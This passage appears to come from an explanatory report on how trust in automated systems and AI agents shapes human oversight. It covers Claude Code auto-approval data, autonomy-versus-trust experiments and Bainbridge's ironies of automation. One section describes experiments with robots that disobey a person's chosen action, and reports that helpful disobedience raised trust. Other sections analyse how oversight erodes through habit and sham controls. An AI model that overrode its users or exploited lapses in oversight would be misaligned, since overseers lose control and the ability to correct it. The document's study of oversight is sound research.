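In the model, a failure lowers trust less when the operator has more experience. If Nina's first payment is wrong, her trust falls from 0.50 to 0.22. If the first error comes after 200 correct payments, her trust falls only from 0.99 to 0.97. Guo and Yang count this as a strength, because most of their participants' trust settled over time. The smaller drop is also sensible if the program never changes, since one error in 201 payments is a good record.

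But suppose the company installs an update just before that error. Most of the 200 successes came from the old version, yet Nina's trust still depends on them. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the system's ability stays constant. An operator who followed their formula would be slow to notice that the system's competence envelope had shrunk.

The order of events doesn't affect the final value either. Twenty successes and one failure give 0.76 whether the failure comes first or last. People may be more sensitive to recent events. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a hidden grid alongside automated searchers, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the objects they found. When the searchers' ability changed from one trial to the next, a model that accounted for the order of trials predicted trust better than one that treated each trial separately. The researchers suggest a bias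 towards recent experience as one explanation.

The most serious gap for oversight is that operators can count only the failures they notice. Guo and Yang assume that the result is clear immediately after each task. With the weights in the example, if the program gets 10% of payments wrong and Nina notices every error, her trust will settle at about 0.64. If she notices only half of the errors, she counts the rest as successes and her trust will settle at about 0.79. If she notices none, it will approach 1. Checking less can therefore raise her trust without any improvement in the program, which gives her a reason to check even less.

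### What a clean record can show

Even an operator who notices every error can learn less than it seems from a record without any. Suppose the program makes 100 payments and all of them are correct. If the true failure rate is *p* and the payments are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 100 times. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

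$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.03$$

So at 95% confidence, the program could still get about 3% of payments wrong. (This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free payments.) If Nina then lets it make 1,000 payments unchecked, about 30 could be wrong. A failure rate of 1% would be even harder to detect, because a program with that rate still has a 37% chance of making 100 payments without an error. Nina would need about 3,000 error-free payments to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

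The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which is often false for software. If the 100 invoices came from ten suppliers, and the program handles every invoice from the same supplier in the same way, Nina has in effect tested only ten cases. The bound then rises from 3% to about 26% of suppliers. The calculation also assumes that she would notice every error. If she catches only half of them, the bound on the true rate is nearly 6%.

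The 3% applies only to payments similar to those in the record. Like the mower's tests on dry grass, it doesn't cover new conditions, such as the first invoice in a foreign currency.

### Good results and sound processes

A correct result can also come from a bad method. Suppose the program pays the office rent by copying last month's amount. Until the landlord raises the rent, it will pay the correct amount, just as a program that reads the invoice would. During that time, Nina can tell the two apart only by checking how the program arrived at the figure. This is a good reason to treat process as a ground for trust separate from performance, as Lee and See do.

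Operators often judge an automated adviser by how things turn out. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, who have the same symptoms. A diagnostic system wrongly rates both as being at very low risk of colon cancer. Mark insists on a further examination, and doctors remove the growths in time. Brian can't afford one and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake in both cases, but one would expect Brian to lose more trust in it.

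They found a milder version of this in their memory test. When a participant's first answer was right and the adviser recommended the wrong picture, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if the participant ended up with the wrong answer and 3.7 if they kept the right one. The advice was equally bad in both cases, so a participant with good judgement should have lost the same amount of trust in each.

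Careful operators may be prone to underestimating a program's errors because they stop them before any harm occurs. If Ruth catches a program sending a payment to the wrong account, the company loses nothing, and she may treat the error as minor. But the company would have lost the money without her check, so the error is strong evidence against letting the program work unchecked.

### Following a robot after seeing it fail

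*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people followed a robot during an emergency evacuation even though they had already seen it make mistakes. This is the best-known counterexample to the updating model, under which a visible failure should make people more cautious.

The setting makes it hard to say why people followed the robot. People who have to leave a building quickly have little time to look for alternatives, so they may follow a robot they don't much trust. They may also assume that someone responsible for the building put the robot there and has tested it. And because researchers cannot ethically put people in a real fire, some participants may suspect that they are in no danger. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, someone who feels safe shows little trust by following the robot. The experiment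 is good evidence that people may still rely on a robot that has recently failed, but weaker evidence that they still trust it. Guo and Yang cite the experiment for the influence of urgency on trust.

Later studies have not found a simple relationship between performance and trust. Dekarske and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Robinette and others as an example of complex interactions in which a robot's performance may not increase trust. They also describe a 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues, however, in which people did respond to failures. Participants drove a remote-controlled car and could choose how much it did by itself. When the car became less reliable, they trusted it less and reduced its autonomy. These drivers could easily take back some control, which people in an evacuation may not be able to do.

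### How users of a coding agent change their oversight

Most participants in these experiments used a system for about an hour and had little to lose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead analyses how people use Claude Code in their own work. Claude Code is a program in which the company's AI model, Claude, edits files and runs commands to write software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to full auto-approval. They can also interrupt Claude at any time.

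| Measure | Starting point | Later point |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, for users with under 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5%, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, for experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in late September 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |

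A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The "longest turns" are those at the 99.9th percentile, so only one in a thousand lasts longer. The median turn barely changed, at about 45 seconds.

Anthropic argues that better models cannot fully explain the longer turns, because turn length grew smoothly and did not jump when a new model came out. It suggests that growing trust is one of several causes, along with more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic says this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Neither explanation involves a loss of trust in Claude, and the earlier growth could likewise have happened without a gain in trust.

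### Whether oversight changes form or disappears

Experienced users auto-approve more of Claude's actions, which suggests less oversight, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests more. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the change could be an improvement where users had been accepting approval prompts without reading them, as Omar does.

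The interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. A user who approves each action can correct Claude by rejecting one. With auto-approval on, the user has to interrupt Claude to make the same correction, so the rate can rise even if the user pays less attention. Anthropic also reports the rise in auto-approval and the rise in interruptions separately, so the extra interruptions might come partly from experienced users who never switched to auto-approval.

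Not every interruption is a safety check. The most common reason Anthropic lists is to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the interruption rate does not measure how closely they watch those turns. To find out, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions and count how many of them users catch.

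Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct. In other products, which customers build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the models' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that people can't practically approve every step of a long task, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Even if that is right, people appear to be less involved in tasks where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

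Claude creates some opportunities for oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops help only if they come at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may not.

### Other explanations for the trends

The data come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

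Auto-approval could become much more common among experienced users because those who use it are more likely to stay. Suppose that 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use auto-approval and 80 never do. Fifteen of the first group and 20 of the second stay long enough to become experienced. If they all use the program equally often, the share of sessions with auto-approval rises from 20% to 43% (15 of 35), even though nobody has changed their habits or gained any trust. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session onwards.

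Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. This could raise the interruption rate without any change in how closely they watch. Since everyone starts with manual approval, some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people who wanted it all along and took a while to change the setting. Programmers can also test code before they release it, so it may be safer for them to stop approving individual steps than for a clerk who sends payments.

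Finally, Anthropic is studying its own product. To its credit, it discloses most of these problems itself, and it has data that outsiders could not easily collect. But it sells Claude Code, and it uses the results to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action, which would make the product slower to use. Claude also classified much of the data, including the reasons for interruptions and the degree of human involvement, and Anthropic says that privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. The larger sample makes the measurements more precise but does not replace an independent study.

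## How trust changes as systems are given more freedom

Claude Code's users let the program do more by itself as they gained experience with it. The amount of freedom a system has may also affect how much its operator trusts it. Suppose Nina's company sets the payment program to send every payment without asking her. The program is no more accurate than before, and she has seen no new results. Her trust may still fall because she can no longer stop a mistake, or rise because she takes the new setting as a sign that the company has confidence in the program.

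A common claim is that trust does not rise in a straight line with autonomy. In this claim, autonomy usually means self-directedness.

### Four possible shapes

If the relationship between freedom and trust were a straight line, each equal increase in freedom would change trust by the same amount. This is hard to test because freedom has no natural unit. A company could have an employee approve every payment a system makes, approve only those above £1,000, read a list of payments afterwards, or see nothing at all. These settings can be ranked by how much freedom they give the system, but nobody can say whether the steps between them are equal. Spacing them differently on a graph could therefore turn a straight line into a curve.

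It is more useful to ask in which direction trust moves from one setting to the next, since spacing doesn't affect that. There are at least four possibilities besides a steady rise:

- A peak, where trust rises up to some intermediate amount of freedom and then falls.
- A rise that levels off, where extra freedom stops making a difference.
- A sudden drop, where trust holds up until the system passes a threshold, such as the point at which Nina can no longer stop a payment.
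- No effect, where trust is the same at every setting. (Strictly speaking this is a straight line, but a flat one.)

How trust changes with freedom matters to anyone who has to decide how much freedom to give a system. If trust peaks at some level of freedom, going beyond that level reduces it. If trust levels off instead, more freedom does not lower it. If freedom has no effect on trust, the designer can choose the level on other grounds, such as safety.

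Earlier research offers some support for several of these shapes. *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which more autonomous robots tended to be trusted more, a table-clearing experiment in which trust was highest at medium autonomy, and a study in which trust dropped when robots did essential tasks without supervision.

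### Usefulness and control

The usual explanation for a peak in trust is that freedom makes a system more useful, because the operator has less to do, but also makes the operator feel less in control. For a peak to appear, the loss of control must matter little at first and a lot later. That is plausible in Nina's case, because the first payments she stops approving are small and the same every month, while the last are large ones to new suppliers.

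A simple formula illustrates the idea:

$$T = ba - ka^2$$

Here *a* is the system's freedom, from 0 (Nina approves everything) to 1 (she approves nothing), and *T* is the change in her trust compared with *a* = 0. The number *b* is how much she values the program's usefulness, and *k* is how much the loss of control bothers her. The slope of the curve is *b* − 2*ka*. Trust stops rising where the slope is zero, which gives the position of the peak:

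$$a = \frac{b}{2k}$$

Better control lowers *k*. For example, the company could give Nina a button that recalls any payment within an hour, so that she loses less when she stops approving payments beforehand. With *b* fixed at 10, the formula gives these results:

| *k* | Freedom at the peak | *T* at the peak | *T* at full freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
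| 6.25 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

As *k* falls, the peak moves right and becomes higher. Once *k* is down to 5, trust rises and then levels off, without falling anywhere in the range. Two research teams could therefore find differently shaped curves just because one gave people a better stop button.

The formula is an illustration, and no one should expect it to fit real data. It produces a peak only because the second term contains *a* squared. If the loss of control grew in proportion to freedom, the result would be a straight line. The useful part is the explanation behind the formula, which experiments can test. More freedom should make people find a system more useful and feel less in control of it, and both should affect their trust.

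### An agent that asks only when it sees a risk

The most detailed test is in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 450 people in the United States used an AI agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat, either with two colleagues about the week's work or with two relatives about a family trip. The other members of the chat were computer-controlled. Beforehand, participants supplied real facts about themselves, including some they would not want the others to know, such as a doctor's appointment or a debt.

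The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, with 50 people in each. They varied how much freedom the agent had:

- With no autonomy, the agent needed approval for every message.
- With "risk-contingent" autonomy, it sent messages by itself but held back any that seemed to contain sensitive information until the participant approved them.
- With full autonomy, it sent everything, and the participant could only watch.

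The study also varied what the agent knew. The agent had access to all the information the participant had supplied, all of it except the private facts, or none of it. Participants then rated their trust on twelve items using a seven-point scale.

The table below sums their regression coefficients. Each figure is the estimated difference in trust relative to trust in an agent that knew everything and always asked.

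| What the agent knew | Always asked | Asked when it saw a risk | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| Everything except private facts | +0.88 | +0.65 | +0.86 |
| Nothing | +0.97 | +0.87 | +0.65 |

In the top row, trust appears to peak at the middle level of freedom. People trusted an agent that knew their secrets about half a point more when it asked only about risky messages than when it asked about all of them. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference between always asking and never asking was not.

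The other two rows have no such peak. There, people trusted the intermediate agent slightly less than the one that always asked, but differences this small could easily be chance, since the standard errors are around 0.22. Averaged over the three rows, the intermediate agent's advantage over the one that always asked shrinks to about 0.05 points.

Zhang and colleagues found an interaction between autonomy and personalisation. Giving the agent access to private facts lowered trust by 0.88 points when it always asked, but by only 0.16 when it asked about risks. Intermediate autonomy reduced the harm that personalisation did to trust, but did not raise trust in general.

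The pattern arose because the setting made a difference only when the agent had secrets to reveal. In the lower two rows it had none, and the detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, so the intermediate agent must have behaved almost exactly like the one that never asked. Zhang and colleagues say that every participant with the intermediate agent received at least one justified request, but this can hardly be true of people whose agent had nothing to reveal.

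### Whether feeling in control explains the result

Under the usual explanation, people should feel less in control as an agent gains freedom, and at the extremes they did. In the two conditions where the agent always asked and had no secrets to reveal, 86% of participants felt in control, compared with 42% where it knew everything and never asked.

But among people whose agent knew their secrets, those with the intermediate agent rated their feeling of control 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale than those who approved every message. A statistical analysis attributed about 0.20 points of extra trust to this feeling. The intermediate agent did not clearly seem more useful. The peak in the top row of the table may therefore have a different cause from the one in the formula, since here a step towards more freedom increased the feeling of control.

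Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and push responsibility onto them, while a rare request comes when it is needed. This is plausible, but the analysis can't prove it because participants rated their control and their trust in the same questionnaire after the chat. Someone who simply liked the agent could have rated both highly.

People can also feel more in control without exercising more control. Every agent that knew the secrets revealed at least one in its messages. When asked whether the messages had contained anything sensitive, 68% of people with the intermediate agent said yes, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who could only watch. Zhang and colleagues present this as better oversight, but the gap between 68% and 62% is only three people (34 and 31 out of 50). Of the people who noticed, 28 with the intermediate agent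 removed something sensitive, compared with 30 of those who approved every message. The two groups protected their secrets about equally well, even though one of them felt more in control.

The detector missed 61 of the 377 messages that revealed something. In an exploratory analysis, people who experienced a miss reported trust about 0.6 points lower. Excluding everyone affected by a detector error increased the intermediate agent's advantage in the top row from 0.49 to 0.72. An agent that asks only about risks is probably less attractive if it often misses them.

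### Confirming each action

Other experiments with office software found weaker effects or none. In *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026), employed adults in Germany used a chatbot to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request once it had the necessary details. The other first showed the details and waited for confirmation. Each participant used only one version, then rated trust on four items, along with transparency, ease of use, usefulness and their own sense of autonomy. The sample is 451 people in the abstract but 462 in the analysis.

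A joint test of all five ratings showed a slight difference between the two versions (Pillai's trace 0.024, p = 0.047), but none of the ratings differed significantly on its own. The p-values for trust and the sense of autonomy were both 1.000 after correction for multiple tests, so the data gave no sign of an effect on either. With about 230 people in each group, the study would very probably have detected a difference in trust of half a standard deviation, but it could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

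The task may explain the result. Participants played a fictional employee, so a wrong booking would not have affected their own travel. The confirmation also only repeated details they had just typed. In Zhang and colleagues' chat, by contrast, the agent could reveal a participant's real debts, although only to simulated relatives. An approval prompt probably affects trust more when the person has something to lose and the prompt contains new information.

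*The autonomy equation* (Geninatti Cossatin, Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a platform for routine office tasks, with 230 participants from various professions. One version had no AI, one had an agent that asked before acting, and one had an agent that acted on low-stakes tasks without asking. Participants trusted the two agents as much as the manual version or slightly more. This fits either no effect of autonomy on trust or a small rise in trust that levels off.

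Adding the agent gave the platform more freedom but also made it more capable, so the comparison with the manual version doesn't isolate the effect of freedom. With the most independent agent, the platform carried out 63% of the tasks it should have, compared with 14% for the manual version, yet trust barely changed. The agent was free to act only on low-stakes tasks, so the experiment can't show whether trust would drop if the agent made important decisions alone.

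Geninatti Cossatin and colleagues prefer the version that asks first because trust in it was least related to how much participants generally wanted to be in control and how readily they trusted others, not because people trusted it most. A company that has to choose one setting for everybody may value this, since people's reactions will depend less on their personality.

Differences in how people respond can also hide an effect. Suppose more freedom lowers Ruth's trust in the payment program from 6 to 4 and raises Omar's from 3 to 5. Their average is 4.5 before and after, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that freedom had no effect.

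### Robots that disobey

In the experiments so far, giving the system more freedom meant having it ask for approval less often. A robot can also be free to do something other than what a person has asked. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments on this kind of freedom. Participants chose a box for a robot to collect, and each box was worth a certain number of points. Some robots could disobey and take a different box.

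The study mainly compared robots that disobeyed to get the participant a better result with robots that disobeyed but got the same result. Participants then played a trust game with the robot. In such games, a player typically decides how much to give a partner who may or may not give something back. This is closer to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust than a questionnaire is, because the player accepts a risk.

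Helpful disobedience generally raised trust compared with disobedience that changed nothing. The exception was a robot that disobeyed to spare the participant a loss but did so unreliably. Participants may have been annoyed at giving up a choice for protection they didn't get.

These results fit poorly with the usual explanation of a peak, because trust was unrelated to how much control people felt they had. In the first two experiments, people felt more in control with the robot whose disobedience changed nothing, but in the last two they felt more in control with the helpful one. Woźniak and colleagues point out that the first two experiments also included a robot that always obeyed and one that acted at random, so people may have judged the others against these.

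Woźniak's project page, *Robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, describes an experiment with four robots, from one that always obeyed to one that acted fully on its own. People felt less in control the more independently the robot acted, as the explanation predicts. Their trust, however, depended on whether the robot used its independence to help or acted unpredictably.

This may differ from Zhang and colleagues' results because control matters to trust when a mistake would hurt. Losing a few points in a game is a minor harm, and a player who expects the robot to choose better has little reason to want control. Someone whose agent may mention a debt to their aunt has more reason to want it. The difference may also come from the measures, since Zhang and colleagues used a questionnaire for both control and trust. Deciding between these explanations would require an experiment that varies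 the stakes and keeps the measure the same.

People trusted the helpful robot and the pointless one differently, even though both were free to disobey. A curve that depends only on the amount of freedom can't represent this difference, but the formula can, because a helpful robot has a higher *b*. Ratings of the helpful robot's cooperativeness also fell into two clusters, which suggests that some people saw it as a partner and others as a machine that wouldn't do as it was told.

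### Telling people that a robot is autonomous

Fallahi and colleagues changed only what people believed about who was controlling the robot. They invited 33 people to a house where a humanoid robot called Pepper asked them to help look after a friend's cat. A person controlled Pepper in every case, but the researchers told 16 participants that it was acting independently and 17 that a person was controlling it.

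The robot asked participants to show an identity document, fill the cat's bowl, solve a sudoku and dance. Filling the bowl tested their judgement, because the robot recommended a clear liquid from a bottle labelled "diluted cleaning solution".

Believing the robot was autonomous made little difference to how much people trusted it. People who believed this rated it as more sincere, at 6.36 compared with 5.16 on an eight-point scale (p = 0.038). The groups did not differ significantly in how capable, reliable or ethical they thought it was, or in how often they did what it asked. Even the difference in sincerity may be due to chance, since four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no effect.

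But the study is too small to show that belief has no effect. In the group that thought the robot was autonomous, 81% filled the bowl, compared with 65% of the others. A real difference of that size would be important, but a study of 33 people would usually miss it. The groups also differed in other ways. The people who thought a person was in control happened to be more conscientious, and they saw an experimenter check the robot before each task, which could affect trust. Still, the result suggests that "autonomous" may not mean much to people when the robot behaves the same way.

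### What would count as evidence for a peak

The study most explicitly described as showing a peak measured team feeling rather than trust. In *Is it me or is it us*, Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) had 94 people work with agents that had no, partial or high autonomy, and asked how much they felt like a team with each. In the article's highlights, they report an inverted U-curve, with the strongest team feeling at partial autonomy.

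According to the abstract, however, team feeling rose and then leveled off: people felt more like a team with a partly autonomous agent than with one that had no autonomy, but there was no difference between partial and high autonomy. The average may have been slightly lower at high autonomy, which would explain the wording of the highlights, but an inverted U requires trust, or in this case team feeling, to fall by more than chance would explain.

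To show that trust peaks, a researcher has to find a rise followed by a fall, which requires testing at least three levels of freedom. Three are enough if trust is clearly higher at the middle level than at either end, but they often miss a real peak. For example, with *b* = 10 and *k* = 6.25, the illustrative curve peaks at a freedom of 0.8. A researcher who tested freedom at 0, 0.5 and 1 would find trust values of 0, 3.4 and 3.75 and report that trust levels off.

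Three levels also can't show that a formula is right. A curve of the form used above, with a constant added, can pass exactly through any three points, so it will fit three averages perfectly even if the true relation is a sudden drop. With five or more levels, a wrong formula could show up as a poor fit.

Testing more levels requires more people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which had 50 people in each condition, the standard error of a difference between two conditions was about 0.22 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter of a point, a researcher would need a standard error of about 0.09. That would take roughly 310 people at each level, or about 1,550 for five levels. Having the same people try every level, as Müller and colleagues did, would reduce this number, but they might then compare the versions and guess what the researcher expects.

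The levels also need to differ only in the amount of freedom. An agent that asks only about risky messages has more freedom than one that always asks, but it also has a good rule for when to ask. To separate the two effects, a researcher could add an agent that asks just as often but about randomly chosen messages. If people trusted it as much as the agent that asks about risky messages, the amount of freedom would explain the result. If they trusted it less, the choice of when to ask would matter more. It would also help to test each level with and without a good stop button. If the usual explanation is right, trust should peak at a higher level of freedom when there is a stop button.

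### Why people who want autonomy still want a stop button

Interviews help to explain why somemight want a machine to have more freedom and still want control over it, though they can't establish exactly how trust changes with that freedom. *Trust your MUM* (Schmitz and Braun, 2025) reports interviews with 21 potential operators of the Modifiable Underwater Mothership, a large underwater vehicle that a German consortium is developing. The interviewees included marine researchers and people who work in shipping safety and offshore energy.

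The interviewees had good reasons to want autonomy. Researchers hoped to explore areas under the Arctic ice that vehicles steered by people can't reach. Others wanted to hand over dull and dangerous work, or to work on shore, close to their families. Yet many interviewees also wanted to be able to intervene at any time. One said an operator should be able to override the system even if this destroyed it. He compared it to running a ship's engine without oil pressure to avoid a collision.

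These wishes conflict, because nobody can continuously monitor or steer the vehicle under the ice. One researcher noted that people who insist on constant control might as well keep using remotely operated vehicles, which have a cable. Some interviewees knew about this conflict and still wanted extensive control.

Their reasons were mostly about particular situations. They doubted that the vehicle could cope with anything its designers had not prepared it for, or with the informal give-and-take between ships that sailors call good seamanship. One interviewee was happy for the vehicle to operate freely in open water, where it could not endanger anyone. Another asked how anyone could be responsible for a machine without full control over its decisions. The interviewees valued autonomy for routine work and wanted oversight for exceptions, a consistent position if they can tell in advance which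 situations will be routine.

Interviewees' idea of control was also flexible. One wanted an emergency stop button no matter how autonomous the vehicle was. But he also described sending the vehicle out of communication range, where no button would work, and still felt in control because he had decided to send it. Schmitz and Braun conclude that people were more willing to delegate when they kept a sense of agency, even if they could not intervene.

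In the illustrative formula, *k* therefore depends on how much control people feel they have. A designer could lower *k* by adding a button that does nothing. Operators would then give the system more freedom without gaining any oversight, and their trust would be less justified than before.

Even a working stop button can add risk. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from space robotics companies for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One company let people abort its system's operations to increase trust, although an abort at the wrong moment could have made the whole operation riskier. Another interviewee worried that human operators would take the controls and burn all the propellant. An operator's preference for a stop button is evidence about trust, but the designer still has to find out whether stopping is safe.

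The interviews with the maritime operators took place between November 2022 and March 2023, before any of them had used the vehicle. Schmitz and Braun say their sample is small and not representative. People may want less control after seeing the vehicle complete a hundred missions, or more control after losing a vehicle.

### What short experiments leave out

The main weakness of the evidence is that most of these experiments varied a system's freedom while keeping its abilities the same. This isolates the effect of freedom, but outside the laboratory, people usually give a system more freedom because it has performed well. The experiments also provide little evidence about over-trust. To study it, a researcher would have to give the same freedom to a competent system and an incompetent one and see whether people could tell the difference. Woźniak and colleagues came closest to this, using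 robots whose help was sometimes unreliable.

Most participants also used the system only briefly. Zhang and colleagues' study took 12 to 15 minutes, and the agent sent five messages. Approval prompts that reassure someone who sees five of them may annoy someone who sees forty a day for six months. Trust also changes as people see more successes and failures, so the setting they trust most on the first day may not be the one they trust most in the sixth month.

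Apart from the trust game and Pepper's requests, the researchers measured trust by asking people about it. Patton's figures showed that such answers are a poor guide to how much people rely on a system.

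## Why human oversight weakens as systems become more reliable

Nina has forty payments a day to check, month after month, and the program gets nearly all of them right. The more reliable the program is, the more likely she is to stop paying attention because she rarely finds an error, lose track of what the program is doing, forget how to make the payments herself, or click "accept" out of habit.

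### The jobs that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described most of this problem decades before anyone supervised a software agent. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to remove them from the system, but left them the tasks that the designers didn't know how to automate. Operators usually had to watch the automatic controls and take over when the controls failed.

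This makes the operator's job harder in a way the designer may not expect. The program Nina uses handles the routine invoices, which taught her what a normal payment looks like. It leaves her the disputed and unusual ones, and she now has less experience to judge them by.

Bainbridge concludes that the person monitoring an automated plant has "an impossible task". The plant's owners install a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator can't check each step, because the computer weighs more factors than a person can and does it faster. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. But if the owners bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check the results.

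Bainbridge's conclusion is too strong for many kinds of work, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Nina can see that a payment has gone to the wrong account without repeating the program's work. The conclusion fits best when there is no simple way to test the result, for example when a controller chooses one of many possible settings for a chemical reaction and nobody will know for hours whether the choice was good.

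### Attention falls when faults are rare

Suppose the program gets 5% of payments wrong when Nina starts using it. With 200 payments a week, she has ten errors to find, so she has good reason to look and plenty of practice. If the manufacturer then cuts the error rate to 0.1%, there is one error every five weeks. Each check takes as much effort as before but almost never finds an error. She starts to answer emails between payments, then while checking them, and when the next error comes she is probably looking at something else.

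Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance going back to Norman Mackworth's work, published in 1950. From these she concludes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People therefore can't do the job of watching for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, which happens even more rarely than the faults.

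As driverless cars become more reliable, the people supervising them go longer without having to step in. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists how far test cars in California drove per "disengagement", when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. For cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, the average rose from 1,244 miles in 2015 to 5,596 in 2017. At 30 miles an hour, the time between disengagements rose from about 41 hours to about 187. The 2017 cars still needed a driver to stay alert while having almost nothing to do.

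Requiring operators to do something at regular intervals doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. Plant managers used to require a written log of instrument readings, but as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, Nina can click an approval prompt without reading it.

Automatic control can also hide a fault from an operator who is paying attention, because it compensates for the fault as it grows. This is normally useful, but it deprives the operator of a warning. If a tank starts to leak, for example, a controller may keep the level steady by pumping in more liquid. The operator sees a normal level until the pump reaches its limit, when the leak is already large. Bainbridge therefore says that automatic systems should monitor their own behaviour for unusual changes and should fail obviously.

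### Losing track of the situation

An operator who notices a fault still has to understand it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is best known for her work on situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 2017 she gave the name "automation conundrum" to the claim that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they have to.

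Endsley gives three causes. One is that operators become less vigilant as they come to trust a system and monitor it for long periods. Another is that the information reaching the operator changes. When Nina typed in payments herself, she saw each supplier's bank details and would have noticed if they changed. The program's summary shows only a name and an amount. Its designer may have left out the bank details to keep the screen tidy, or without thinking about it.

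The remaining cause is passivity. A person can follow someone else's decisions without working out what the situation is, which they would have to do if they were deciding themselves. Nina may have approved a supplier's last thirty payments without knowing what the company buys from it.

Operators need time to regain awareness of what a plant is doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic controls doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information. If the plant can safely run for several minutes while the operator thinks, a manual takeover may still work. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, Bainbridge says the response must be automatic, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't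 automate the response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

How much awareness people lose depends partly on what else they do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that drivers who did something unrelated to driving while using either kind of automation were less aware of the situation than manual drivers. Adaptive cruise control only manages the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, so the driver still has to watch the road, while a highly automated car lets the driver look away for longer.

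The evidence on cars that automate part of the driving is less consistent. In the meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies recording a marked increase in glances away from the road while the automation was on, though this was not consistent across the literature. Mixed findings make sense if automation harms attention mainly by giving people the chance to do other things, since only some will take it. Nina would probably stay more attentive if her manager hadn't filled the time the program saved her.

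### Manual skill fades

Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new setting quickly and smoothly, with few actions. Beginners overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. According to Bainbridge, physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when. Experts who have spent years monitoring may therefore have become beginners again. When they take over, they may make the process swing back and forth and be unable to tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

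Operators usually need to take manual control because something has gone wrong, so the job then calls for more skill than normal.

Knowledge also fades. People find it harder to recall what they seldom use, and Bainbridge argues that they only really learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. In 1983 she reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have those skills. Ruth may be a good overseer of the payment program because she paid invoices by hand for ten years, experience that someone hired next year only to approve its payments will not have.

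Bainbridge argues this but does not measure how fast skills fade. The studies she cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and she infers that experienced operators who stop practising become like inexperienced ones. That is plausible for the timing of fine adjustments, but less obvious for a task like reading an invoice, which Nina would probably remember how to do after a year's break.

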